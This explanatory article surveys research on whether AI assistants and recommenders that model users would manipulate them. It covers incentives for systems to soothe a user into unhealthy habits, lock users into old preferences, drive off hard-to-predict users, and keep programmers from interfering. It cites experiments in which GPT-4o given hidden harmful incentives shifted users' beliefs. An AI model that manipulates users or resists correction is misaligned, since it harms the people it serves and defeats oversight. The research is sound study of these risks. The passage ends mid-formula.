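# Whether AI systems that model their users would shape those users' beliefs, memories and goals

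## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI assistants and recommender systems (the programs that decide what a person sees in a feed or on a shopping or video site) adapt to the people who use them. To do that they need a *user model*, which is whatever a system stores or computes about a person that lets it predict their traits, mental states or responses. A user model can include both recorded facts, such as a name or a past order, and inferences. Researchers in AI safety ask whether a capable system with a good user model would alter the person it models, and whether it might instead keep that person from changing.

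Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the problem with an invented user, Alice, who has health issues. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and order her fast food. The assistant can respect her earlier wishes by refusing or her current ones by complying, but it can't do both.

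So far, Alice has changed her mind without the assistant's influence, and the only difficulty is whether it should obey the earlier Alice or the later one. Carroll and colleagues then suppose that the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that during training, soothing her worries about her health led to more satisfaction than continually urging her to eat well. The best-scoring behaviour is then to ignore her first request, calm her down, and support a routine of unhealthy eating. The later Alice is genuinely satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, but the earlier Alice might find the outcome horrifying and regard the influence as manipulative.

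A log of the last exchange would look the same in both versions, with a request for fast food followed by an order. The versions differ in how the request came about.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that if some steps towards a highly capable system's goal involve its users, the system has an incentive to "optimize" those users along with everything else, unless its designers specifically prevent it. Even a system that faithfully carries out instructions will forecast more success in futures where users give it easier ones, such as "Order me a burger" rather than "help me get my health back".

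### Four claims

It is tempting to go straight from "the assistant knows Alice well" to "the assistant will change Alice". At least four claims lie along the way, and each needs its own support:

- Capacity: the system can predict how Alice would respond to the various things it might tell her.
- Incentive: the system's *objective*, the quantity that its training pushes up, comes out higher if Alice changes.
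- Pursuit: the system in fact behaves in the way that the objective rewards.
- Effect: Alice ends up different from how she would otherwise have been.

Capacity here means *response prediction*, which is narrower than knowing a lot about Alice. It is the ability to predict what she would do if the system said one thing or another. For example, a system might predict that she would stop worrying if told that one burger does no harm, but would resist if told that her doctor is overcautious. Forecasting that she will want a burger on Friday night is different, because it predicts what she would do anyway. A system that can only make that kind of forecast would need trial and error to find a message that changes what she does.

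Capacity can exist without incentive. A model trained purely to predict the next line in an archive of old conversations might predict very well how Alice would answer a soothing message. But nothing it produces can alter the archive, so changing Alice would not make its predictions more accurate.

For the second claim, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) informally define incentives in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training or reduces its loss, the corresponding measure of error. An *influence incentive* is an incentive for behaviour that changes a person's mental state. The first two claims are not fully independent, because the incentive depends partly on how much power the system has over people. If its outputs barely affect anyone, changing people may be impossible or not worth the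 effort. The incentive will often exist when influencing people is easy, because many objectives depend on what people do.

An AI system may also fail to pursue an incentive. Soothing Alice might score best, but an assistant that never discovered this during training may keep suggesting lentil soup. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues list several possible reasons: too little data, too little training, a system of low ability, or a local optimum, where training settles on a strategy that beats all the similar ones and never reaches a better, less similar one. They reserve the word "intent" for a system that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. A system can pursue an incentive without intent in this sense, for example through a habit of soothing that training happened to reinforce.

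Pursuit can also have no effect. The assistant tries to soothe Alice every evening, but she stays as worried as before because her blood tests came back that morning.

A system can also affect its users when none of the other claims hold. A restaurant finder that ranks strictly by distance has no user model and gains nothing from Alice's tastes, but if the nearest restaurant is a burger bar, she may well acquire a taste for burgers. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a state *manipulable* if deliberate action can easily bring about harm, and *unstable* if action not aimed at it can do so. They compare this with computer security, where a secure system withstands attackers and a safe one withstands ordinary use. Their method removes the incentive to influence a person, so it suits cases where the person would be fine as long as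 nothing is trying to influence them. It won't protect Alice if ordinary, untargeted recommendations are enough to wear down her resolve.

People change even without an AI system, which further complicates the word "effect". Carroll and colleagues therefore measure influence against how a person would have developed if the system had done nothing. Suppose Alice would have dropped her diet by March without an assistant. If she drops it by March with one, in just the same way, then by this measure the assistant has not influenced her, however encouraging it was. Only one of the two courses of events ever happens, so anyone applying the measure has to estimate the other.

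By the same yardstick, an assistant can also affect a person by keeping her from changing. Suppose Alice recovers and, without the assistant, would have relaxed her rule about fast food. An assistant trained to satisfy the wishes she had on the first day may score best by continuing to refuse, and perhaps by talking her back into the rule whenever she wavers. This is called *lock-in*, which means keeping a person's preferences or beliefs as they were at some earlier time when the person would otherwise have changed them. A designer who worries only about systems that change people could unknowingly build one that locks them in.

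Which way an objective pushes depends a great deal on whether it counts Alice's judgment at the start, along the way or at the end. Carroll and colleagues work this out in a formal model of changing preferences. Whether Alice would have grounds for complaint is a separate question that depends partly on what counts as manipulation, which philosophers define in competing ways.

### How developers train these systems

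A *language model* is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that it assigns that writing as high a probability as possible. To produce text, the program picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats. At this stage the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a strong model at this stage completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida, and was soon listing facts about the calendar.

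Turning such a model into an assistant usually involves *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and score. Four terms come with it. The *state* is the situation the system faces, which for an assistant is roughly the conversation so far plus anything it has stored about the user. An *action* is something it can do, such as give a particular reply. The *reward* is a number that scores how things went. The *policy* is the system's rule for choosing actions, given the state, and in most cases it is a matter of probabilities: in this situation, this reply with such-and-such a chance. Training alters the policy so as to raise the total reward that it can be expected to collect,

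r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they are. With γ at 0.9, a pleased Alice ten steps from now counts for about a third as much as a pleased Alice today. Developers can also cut the sum off after a fixed number of steps. How far ahead the consequences of an action count in training is the *optimisation horizon*. With a horizon of one step, an assistant that annoys Alice today gets no credit for the gratitude she feels next month.

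Reinforcement learning needs a reward. In a game, the reward can be the points scored. There is no such score for a good answer to a worried person, so developers mostly rely on human judgement, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's preferences between alternative answers and use these to train a second model, the *reward model*, which estimates how much people would like any given answer. Finally, they run reinforcement learning on the language model, using the reward model's estimates as the reward. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Another part uses reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics, so the reward doesn't depend on human approval.

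The people who do the comparing are generally external, paid annotators rather than the people who later use the product, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A developer could also train directly on users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up or how long they stay. The assistant in the Alice story is trained this way, on Alice's own satisfaction.

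*Recommender systems* have the simpler job of choosing and ordering existing items. European Union law defines them broadly. Article 3 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, covers any fully or partly automated system that an online platform uses to suggest information to people or to decide its order or prominence, including in answer to a search. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray and colleagues, 2022) reports that most recommenders, at their core, optimise some form of *engagement*, such as clicks, though they take many other signals into account.

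Engagement is a stand-in for what people value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, observe that people may reply to a post because it made them angry, or watch addictive videos out of temptation, and that neither shows they value the content. An annotator's approval is also a stand-in, and so is Alice's satisfaction if her original concern was her health.

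### Beliefs, memories, goals and conduct

"Changing a person" can mean several things, and a system could do one of them without the others.

Philosophers commonly distinguish beliefs from desires by how each relates to the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to come to fit a desire. This difference affects how anyone could tell that something had gone wrong. If the assistant persuades Alice that weekly fast food carries no risk for someone in her condition, her doctor can check the claim against the facts. If it leads her to care less about her health, there may be nothing comparable to check. Some philosophers, including Plato, Aristotle and Kant, have held that desire aims at what seems good, much as belief aims at what is true. That view leaves some room for mistaken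 desires, but showing that a desire is mistaken takes an argument about what is good, which a medical test can't settle.

Memory overlaps with belief. Psychologists and philosophers distinguish *episodic* memory, of events in one's own past, from *semantic* memory, of facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017) adds *prospective* memory, which is remembering to do something one had planned. Alice may recall sitting in the surgery (episodic), know that her blood pressure was high (semantic), or remember at the right moment that she meant to cook tonight (prospective). Any one of these can fail while the others still work. The kinds can also mix, and the entry gives the example of a man who remembers that he visited a tower as a child, but only because his parents later told him so. He knows a fact about himself but no longer recollects the visit. An assistant with a long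 record of someone's conversations could similarly become the source of some of what that person remembers about their own past.

Memory can also fail at more than one stage. On the standard account in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person encodes information, stores it and later retrieves it, and retrieval often depends on cues. If an assistant never mentioned the doctor's warning, Alice's stored memory of it would remain intact, but she might think of it less and less.

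Goals are different from passing wants. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of partial plans, which people use to organise what they do over time. Alice's first instruction looks like a plan in this sense. She settled a question in advance, presumably because she expected to feel differently when hungry. Someone who wants to lose weight but wants ice cream more will probably eat the ice cream without having given up on losing weight. So when Alice made her later request, she may have dropped the plan, or she may have been giving in to a craving for one evening. She could type the same words in either case.

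Conduct is what a person does. A system could change Alice's conduct and little else about her, for example by putting the burger at the top of the list at the hour when she is usually hungriest. A system also observes conduct directly, but it has to infer the rest, and the inference is rough. Carroll and colleagues use the term *cognitive state* for everything in a person that affects how they judge outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. They group these together because existing methods for learning what people want do too. Someone who turns down breakfast because they have just eaten one has not changed their values, but a method that learns from the refusal alone may not be able to distinguish a full stomach from a change in values. Alice might order the burger because she now thinks the risk is small, because she has forgotten the doctor's warning, because she cares less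 than she did, or because it was first on the list. The assistant would record the same order in all four cases, and perhaps the same good rating.

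## What an AI system's model of a user contains and how well it predicts

An AI assistant's model of a user can contain much more than a log of orders and ratings. Some of the information is in written notes and some is in the network's internal activity. A developer can also build a simulation of a person and question it. Most tests of these user models measure how well they capture what a person is like, or what the person would do without the system's influence. Steering someone requires predicting how they would respond to what the system does, and there is much less evidence on how well user models predict that.

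### Notes that carry over between conversations

A language model on its own retains nothing once a conversation ends, so developers add a *memory* system that saves short notes about the user and feeds them back to the model as text in later conversations. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, the model saves a note by calling an internal tool named "bio".

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what those notes contain, using data that 80 regular ChatGPT users had obtained under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated for research. Sixty-five of the users had notes on file, for a total of 2,050 notes.

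ChatGPT saved most of the notes without being asked. The researchers searched the message that triggered each note for phrases such as "remember", "store" or "add to memory", and found them in only 84 cases (4%). The search would miss requests worded in unusual ways, but these are unlikely to change the result much.

About half the notes (52%) described the user's mental life. Of these, 73% recorded desires, a category ranging from preferences to life goals. Intentions appeared in 16%, emotions in 14% and beliefs in 11%. One note recorded a fear of failure over major career decisions. Another recorded that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classified the notes, and on a smaller sample its labels matched two researchers' labels 93% of the time.

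Personal data as defined by the GDPR also appeared in 28% of the notes, and 35% of participants had notes containing health information, although OpenAI states in its documentation that ChatGPT is trained not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. The labels for these categories are rougher, since GPT-4o and the researchers agreed 74% of the time.

Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the notes are directly grounded in what the user had said. That figure measures how much the wording of the notes overlaps with the user's messages and earlier notes. It falls to 47% when the comparison includes only the message that triggered the note. A note can share the user's wording and still draw a wrong inference, so they also had GPT-4o grade each note against the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported.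 Some of the 9% probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see, but others claimed more than the conversation supported. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved the note that the user likes Nirvana.

An AI system's note about a user can be grounded in a conversation and still be false. For example, if a user asks on a friend's behalf about quitting cannabis, the system may record that the user uses cannabis.

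The same team built a tool, *Attribution Shield*, that works on the user's side. They trained open-weight models (ones anyone can download) to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, so that the tool can warn a user what a message is likely to reveal and propose a less revealing version. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. Over 94% of the rewritten messages prevented the system from tying the sensitive fact to the user while keeping the original intent, which the researchers judged by similarity of meaning. The imitated notes are only about 60% similar to ChatGPT's real ones. The protection also limits personalization, since an assistant that can't tell whether a question is about Alice can't fit the answer to her.

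### Whether the notes keep up with the person

People rarely say when an old fact about them is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this problem. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day, then months later asks how to recover from a leg broken playing basketball. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that then plans a bike commute has failed to infer that the user can't cycle with a broken leg.

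The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, each within a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the new message changes the same fact that the old one established, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a flat in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact implies a change in another, as in the example of the leg and the commute. For each scenario, the researchers asked a direct question (does the user still cycle to work?), made a request that assumes the old fact is still true (please plan maintenance for the bike the user rides daily), and made an ordinary request whose answer depends on the new fact (suggest a commute for this week).

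The best model without a special memory system, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. In the easier half of the scenarios, Gemini got 92% of the direct questions and 71% of the ordinary requests right, but it rejected the false assumption only 30% of the time. In the harder half, the figures were 69%, 55% and 14%. So a model may be able to state that the user has stopped cycling and still help with the daily bike ride when the user's question assumes they still cycle.

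LightMem, an existing memory system, retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of the cases with a false assumption but still got 99% of those retrieved cases wrong, so retrieval was not the main obstacle. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that determines which older notes to retire as each new message arrives. It raised the score of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, from 8.7% to 68.0%, though it handled fewer of the ordinary requests than Gemini did.

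These models date from March 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since, so the exact scores are probably out of date. A few scenarios also require a bold inference. In one, the system should conclude that a user has moved away from Portland because they found a desert scorpion in their boot, although a careful assistant might wonder whether the user was on holiday.

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) also found that both plain models and memory systems often relied on outdated facts, which its scoring penalized. It simulated users over weeks and months, with an average of 1,171 additions, updates and deletions per user in the quarterly version. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write notes that include their evidence, the situations they apply to, and whether they are still current. On a multiple-choice test of changing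 preferences, a large model scored 44.6% with no memory, 48.9% with the best rival memory system, 53.7% with these notes, and 56.9% with the full history. When the model had to write its own answer, the notes improved its performance but the full history did not.

An out-of-date note can lead an assistant to work against a change in a person's life, even if the assistant has no incentive to do so. If Alice's file still contained the note "strict diet" a year after she recovered, the assistant would keep suggesting salads.

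### Traits in the network's internal activity

An assistant would still have a model of its user even if someone deleted every note it had saved. As its neural network processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, which can carry information about the user that nobody typed in. Researchers read this information with a *probe*, a small program they train to predict a trait from the activations. They can also shift the activations in the direction that corresponds to a trait and check whether the assistant's answers change.

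TalkTuner, a 2024 prototype, showed users a chat model's estimates of their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Its designers obtained these by training probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open-weight model. A dashboard beside the chat displayed the estimates, and users could change them.

A probe's accuracy is easy to over-read. If someone mentions their grandchildren, the words alone give away a good deal about their age, and a probe that gets the age right may only be picking up the words. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with two reference points. The floor is what simple features of the input already predict, and the ceiling is what the full input could predict. What counts is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

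(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies that claim language models represent geography, the state of a board game, truth, and the demographics of their users. Some of the claims held up against a baseline computed from the input text alone, while the text largely explained others. When a probe scores close to the baseline, its success is weak evidence that the network computes anything beyond what is on the surface of the text. The network may still use the information, but testing this requires changing its activations.

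In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted models of users from three small open-weight language models. After each conversation, they gave the language model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as continent, education and trust in AI, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They treat these probabilities as the model's belief about the user, whether or not the belief is true. They then trained two linear maps, A and B, to make a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation, answer the questions as the first copy did. A compresses the first copy's activations h from the conversation into a list of 128 numbers, v = Ah. B converts this list into a vector that is added to the second copy's activations h′, giving h′ + Bv. The second copy therefore gets all its information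 about this particular user from the 128 numbers.

When the researchers edited the numbers to try to switch a single attribute in Llama-3.1-8B, for example from male to female, 78% of the answers flipped. The same technique on the raw activations flipped 21%, and a push in a random direction flipped 13%. Editing the numbers also changed some free-form output, such as a film recommendation, with the prompt left as it was. However, on average, the edits also changed 37% of the answers about the other attributes.

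Holmov and colleagues also found that tests with artificial prompts overstate how well a probe works. Probes they trained on prompts with an explicit cue about the user scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts, but around 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on such conversations. Both kinds of probe were predicting the model's own belief about the user, so the scores don't measure how often that belief was correct.

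*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examines recommender systems that use plain-language user profiles. Inside the model, the profiles formed well-separated groups based on their wording, though these looked like groups of users with shared tastes. A probe for a user's favourite genre was right 44.9% of the time, compared with 53.0% for always guessing romance.

### Simulations of individuals

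In a simulation, a language model uses information a person has given, such as an interview, a survey or a set of past ratings, to answer new questions as that person would.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* compares three kinds of information about a person for predicting how that person will rate things. Examples of the person's earlier ratings were the most informative, followed by a "value profile", a short plain-language description of the values that seem to lie behind those ratings. Demographic facts were the least informative. The value profile kept about 70% of the useful information in the examples.

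Some of the accuracy of any simulation of a person comes from knowledge of people in general. *VISTA* (2026) turns a person's survey answers into a list of numbers and uses it to steer a language model's answers to survey questions held back from the method. To check whether the simulation had captured anything particular to the person, the researchers swapped in another respondent's numbers. The predictions got worse. On one data set the drop was twice as large as with a method that puts the same evidence in the prompt, and on another it was about five times as large. On the first data set, though, information about the individual added little for any of the models they tried.

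A developer could in principle try ten different messages on a simulated Alice to see which one she gives in to. A file of notes alone doesn't allow this. But matching real people's survey answers doesn't test whether a simulation can predict how they would react to such messages. A simulated Alice could get 90% of the real Alice's opinions right and still react to a soothing message in a way the real Alice wouldn't.

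### Predicting how a person will respond

Knowing what someone believes should help somewhat in predicting how they will react. A forum post, *Language Models Model Us*, argues that a deceptive system would need a strong model of its listener, because it loses the listener's trust as soon as it tells them something they find unbelievable. This is a reason to expect user models to be useful for manipulation, but few experiments have tested how useful current ones are.

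One that does is PUPPET, which Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant picked a realistic request for advice about work or study, money, privacy, health or relationships, and filled in a questionnaire on their background, values and personality. Participants then rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again.

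The six conditions differed in two respects. GPT-4o had either a harmful hidden incentive, a prosocial one or none, and it either received the person's questionnaire answers or did not. Harmful incentives included making the user emotionally dependent, normalising overwork and pushing sponsored products. The prosocial versions ran the other way, for example towards rest or cheaper alternatives. The average shifts in belief, in points, were:

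| Hidden incentive | Generic | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +9.7 | +10.4 |
| Prosocial | −2.8 | −0.4 |
| None | +3.5 | −0.5 |

In the first two rows, a positive number means a shift towards what the incentive favoured. Only the harmful incentives clearly moved people. Shen and colleagues suggest that the prosocial ones had less effect because many participants may have already agreed with them. Personalisation made no significant difference. Individuals varied far more than the averages did, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 21 to 23 points in every condition.

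The paper also reports an average shift of 5.8 points across the four conditions with a hidden incentive, compared with 1.4 points without one. The 5.8 figure does not match the table, where the four conditions average about 4.2 points. It does match if one reverses the signs of the two prosocial results, in which case it would measure movement in the harmful direction. The contrast between the harmful and prosocial rows is the more reliable result.

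The researchers then asked four language models to predict each participant's second rating from the statement, the first rating and the transcript. The correlation between the predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people. The predictions were off by 14 to 17 points on average.

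According to the abstract, the models systematically underestimated the size of the shifts, but the detailed results are more mixed. The real shift averaged 3.3 points. GPT-4o predicted 2.0 and DeepSeek V3.1 predicted 3.2, but Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted 5.5 and Llama 3.1 70B predicted 6.1. Adding the participant's demographics and personality scores raised DeepSeek's correlation from 0.38 to 0.42 and barely changed the other three models' correlations.

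This falls short of the ability to steer, because a system trying to influence Alice has to make its prediction before it sends the message. The models here read the whole conversation, including everything the participant typed, so a remark like "I hadn't thought of that" could reveal the answer. The first rating also helps, because someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up.

### From predicting people to choosing a message

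Even if a model predicted shifts before the conversation began and still reached a correlation of 0.4 across a thousand people, it might be useless for deciding what to tell Alice.

Each participant in PUPPET had one conversation. How much a participant shifted afterward depended partly on how easily that person is moved in general and partly on how well the conversation worked on them, and a correlation across people mixes these two effects.

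A hypothetical example illustrates the difference. Suppose that shifts across people have a standard deviation of 22 points, as in PUPPET, but that switching between the available messages changes the result for any one person with a standard deviation of only 5 points. A forecaster that can roughly tell gullible people from stubborn ones, but doesn't know which message suits whom, could reach a correlation of 0.4 and still choose messages for each person no better than chance. A second forecaster that knows exactly how much better or worse each message will work on each person, but not how easily people are moved in general, would have a correlation across people of only 5/22, or about 0.23. Despite its lower correlation, the second forecaster is the one that could steer people, because it would pick the best message every time.

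A researcher can't cleanly compare ten messages by trying them all on the same person, because the first may change how the person responds to the second. But an experiment could test how well a model chooses messages for individuals. The model would rank ten candidate messages for each participant. A random half of the participants would get their top-ranked message, and the rest would get one of their ten at random. The difference between the two groups' average shifts in belief would measure how much more persuasive the model's choice is than a random one.

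How large might it be? The following calculation is illustrative, and its inputs are assumptions. Suppose that the effects of different messages on Alice follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that a model's predictions of those effects correlate with the truth at 0.4, this time across messages for the same person. The model picks the best-looking of ten. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen message *looks* 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one. Since the predictions are imperfect, only 0.4 of that advantage is real:

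0.4 × 5 × 1.54 ≈ 3.1 points

That is the expected gain over sending one of the ten at random. With perfect predictions the gain would be 7.7 points, and with a correlation of zero there would be none. Writing more candidates increases the gain, but each extra candidate adds less: sending the one predicted to do best out of a hundred would gain about 5.0 points. Doubling the correlation to 0.8 would raise the gain from ten candidates to 6.2 points.

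Some of this gain doesn't require a model of Alice, because some messages work better on nearly everyone and a company can find those by ordinary testing on its users. Suppose the 5-point spread combines a general part, with a standard deviation of 4, and a part specific to Alice, with a standard deviation of 3 (the squares add, so 16 + 9 = 25). A system that knew the general part perfectly but nothing about Alice would gain 4 × 1.54, or about 6.2 points. Perfect knowledge of her as well would raise the gain to 7.7, so the user model would add about 1.5 points. It would add more if people differed more in what persuades them. PUPPET can't show how much they differ, because it observed each person only once.

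## Why a system may score better by changing its users

An assistant that could pick the best of ten messages for Alice would have a use for that ability only if moving her raised its score. The case for thinking that it often would rests on three premises:

1. The system's score depends on what users do, such as clicking, giving a rating or coming back the next day.
2. What users do depends on their cognitive state, θ.
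3. What the system shows them affects θ.

If *a* is everything the system shows a user over some period, and θ(*a*) is the state she ends up in, then the score is some function f(*a*, θ(*a*)). The system's output may therefore score well either because it suits her as she is or because it turns her into someone who clicks more.

The premises establish only that changing users can affect the score. The system has an incentive to change them only if at least one change within its reach would raise the score on balance. Some changes lower it, as when a user gets annoyed and deletes the app.

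None of the premises involves a user model, so a system could gain from changing a user's state even if it cannot represent that state. A user model matters because it makes it easier to find the outputs that cause the change.

### Predictable users and easier instructions

The computer scientist Stuart Russell applied this argument to social media in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks does better if it changes people's preferences to make them more predictable, rather than just showing people what they already like. He also argues that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click.

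Predictable users help a click-maximiser only if it can be sure of something they will click. Someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but no use to it. Suppose a reader wants sport on half her mornings and politics on the other half, and the recommender can't predict which she will want. If it can show only one post, it gets a click half the time. If she comes to want politics every morning, it gets a click every time, although she reads no more than before. Russell's claim about social media depends on whether extreme views have this effect on people.

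Yudkowsky's more general argument, about any goal whose steps involve users, also applies to programmers. A system that would do better after improving itself would, by default, have an incentive to keep them from interfering. A companion page, Arbital's *User maximization*, attributes the incentive to seek easier instructions to where the user appears in the formula. If the instructions are a constant, the system can improve its score only by getting better at the task, but if they are a variable inside the formula, it can also do so by changing them. Suppose an assistant has a 30% chance of restoring Alice's health and a 99% chance of ordering her a burger. Talking her into asking for the burger raises its chance of success by 69 percentage points, probably far more than it could gain by improving its health advice.

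This version assumes a system that forecasts how its actions will affect users and chooses accordingly. Many systems don't plan this way. For them, the argument depends on whether training would produce and reinforce behaviour that changes users, which researchers can test.

### Systems that alter their own data

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can score better by getting better at prediction, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean any change that a learner causes in its own incoming data. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it warned of.

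In a recommender, the shift can come from changes in individual people's interests or in who uses the service. Inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive off moderates. The platform's users could then become more extreme and more predictable as a group, as Russell's argument would lead us to expect, even if no individual's opinions had changed.

Krueger and colleagues divide the incentives that are *present* into *revealed* and *hidden* ones. An incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the incentivised behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise.

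A recommender could raise its accuracy by driving away users who are hard to predict. If its training doesn't account for which users return, this incentive is hidden, meaning that no amount of that training would teach the recommender to act on it. The incentive stays hidden until someone changes the training method. If the recommender is merely too weak to find the strategy, a larger model might find it under the same training method.

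The researchers built what they call unit tests to see which training methods hide the incentive. These problems are so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. In the first, the learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, and its score is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so guessing zero for each gives the lowest expected error in any single round. The second number has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner's last guess for the second was above 0.5, in which case the variance drops to zero.

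Guessing *c* for a number with mean 0 and variance 1 gives an expected squared error of 1 + *c*², so guessing 0.5 (strictly, slightly more) instead of 0 adds 0.25 to the expected error. It also removes an expected error of σ² at the next step, so it lowers the total error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, a learner that guesses 0 for the second number has a total error that averages 2 per step, while one that keeps guessing 0.5 averages about 1.25. In the recommender example, this corresponds to showing people a slightly worse article today because that makes them easier to predict tomorrow.

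Ordinary training passed the test. It adjusts each guess in the direction that would have reduced the error just made, which on average pulls the second guess back towards zero. The reduction in error on the other number comes one step later and is never used in the adjustment.

*Population-based training* often failed, even though the researchers had not changed the measure of performance. This method trains many learners side by side and periodically overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner whose second guess has drifted above 0.5 soon has a lower total error than its neighbours, so it gets copied. Selection depends only on a learner's results, regardless of how it got them. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter gaps between rounds of copying.

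In the second test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next turn. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should maximize only the present turn's score and never cooperate. Most agents with plain training behaved that way, but population-based training again often produced cooperation. More surprisingly, so did Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward to expect from each action, in 10 of 30 runs without a population. An agent that mostly repeats its moves tends to cooperate just after cooperating, when rewards are higher, so it credits the present move with points that the last one earned. This happened only from starting conditions that the researchers had chosen, but it means that setting the discount factor to zero does not guarantee that a system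 will ignore the future.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes its users more predictable, the next learner gets the benefit. In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour, cooperation, almost to the level seen in ordinary training, but with ten learners and copying at every step, it still occurred up to 20% of the time.

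They then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing someone an article always increased their interest in its topic, and how often users came back depended on how much they liked the top article. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated. Users in the simulation change no matter what the recommender does, so the relevant result is the difference between the training methods. At the same accuracy, population-based training changed users more than ordinary training did, but only above about 60% accuracy, apparently because weaker predictors couldn't exploit the incentive.

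Context swapping did not help here and mostly interfered with learning. The copies of the user population grow different over time, so what works in one may be wrong in another.

Few assistants are trained with this exact form of population-based training. But a company that runs several versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the best user ratings also selects on results, however each version got them. If one version gets the best ratings because it has made its users easier to please, the company will keep it, even if each version's training completely hid the incentive to change users. Krueger and colleagues did not test this case, but the same logic applies.

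### Drawing the path from output to score

A designer can use unit tests to examine a training method, and can examine the objective before training anything by drawing a *causal influence diagram*. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for what it is trained to maximise, and circles for everything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew one for a recommender that earns rewards for clicks. They first explain why it needs a circle for something the system never observes. Two students have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but they will respond differently to an article about the federal government. The diagram therefore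 includes the user's hidden interests, θ, and two kinds of path lead from a recommendation to a reward:

recommendation → recorded clicks → reward

recommendation → θ → later clicks → later reward

Developers want the system to use the first path, but the second lets it raise its score by changing the user's interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans stress that this is different from corrupting the reward itself, since the click counter still works properly and counts only real clicks.

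Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, supply the formal test. Let U be the total score and X a variable such as the user's opinion. Suppose the system is following its best policy, and imagine that it could choose some other output *d* that acted on X alone, while everything else responded to its actual output. Call the resulting score U with X set by *d*, or U(X_d). There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy,

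E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

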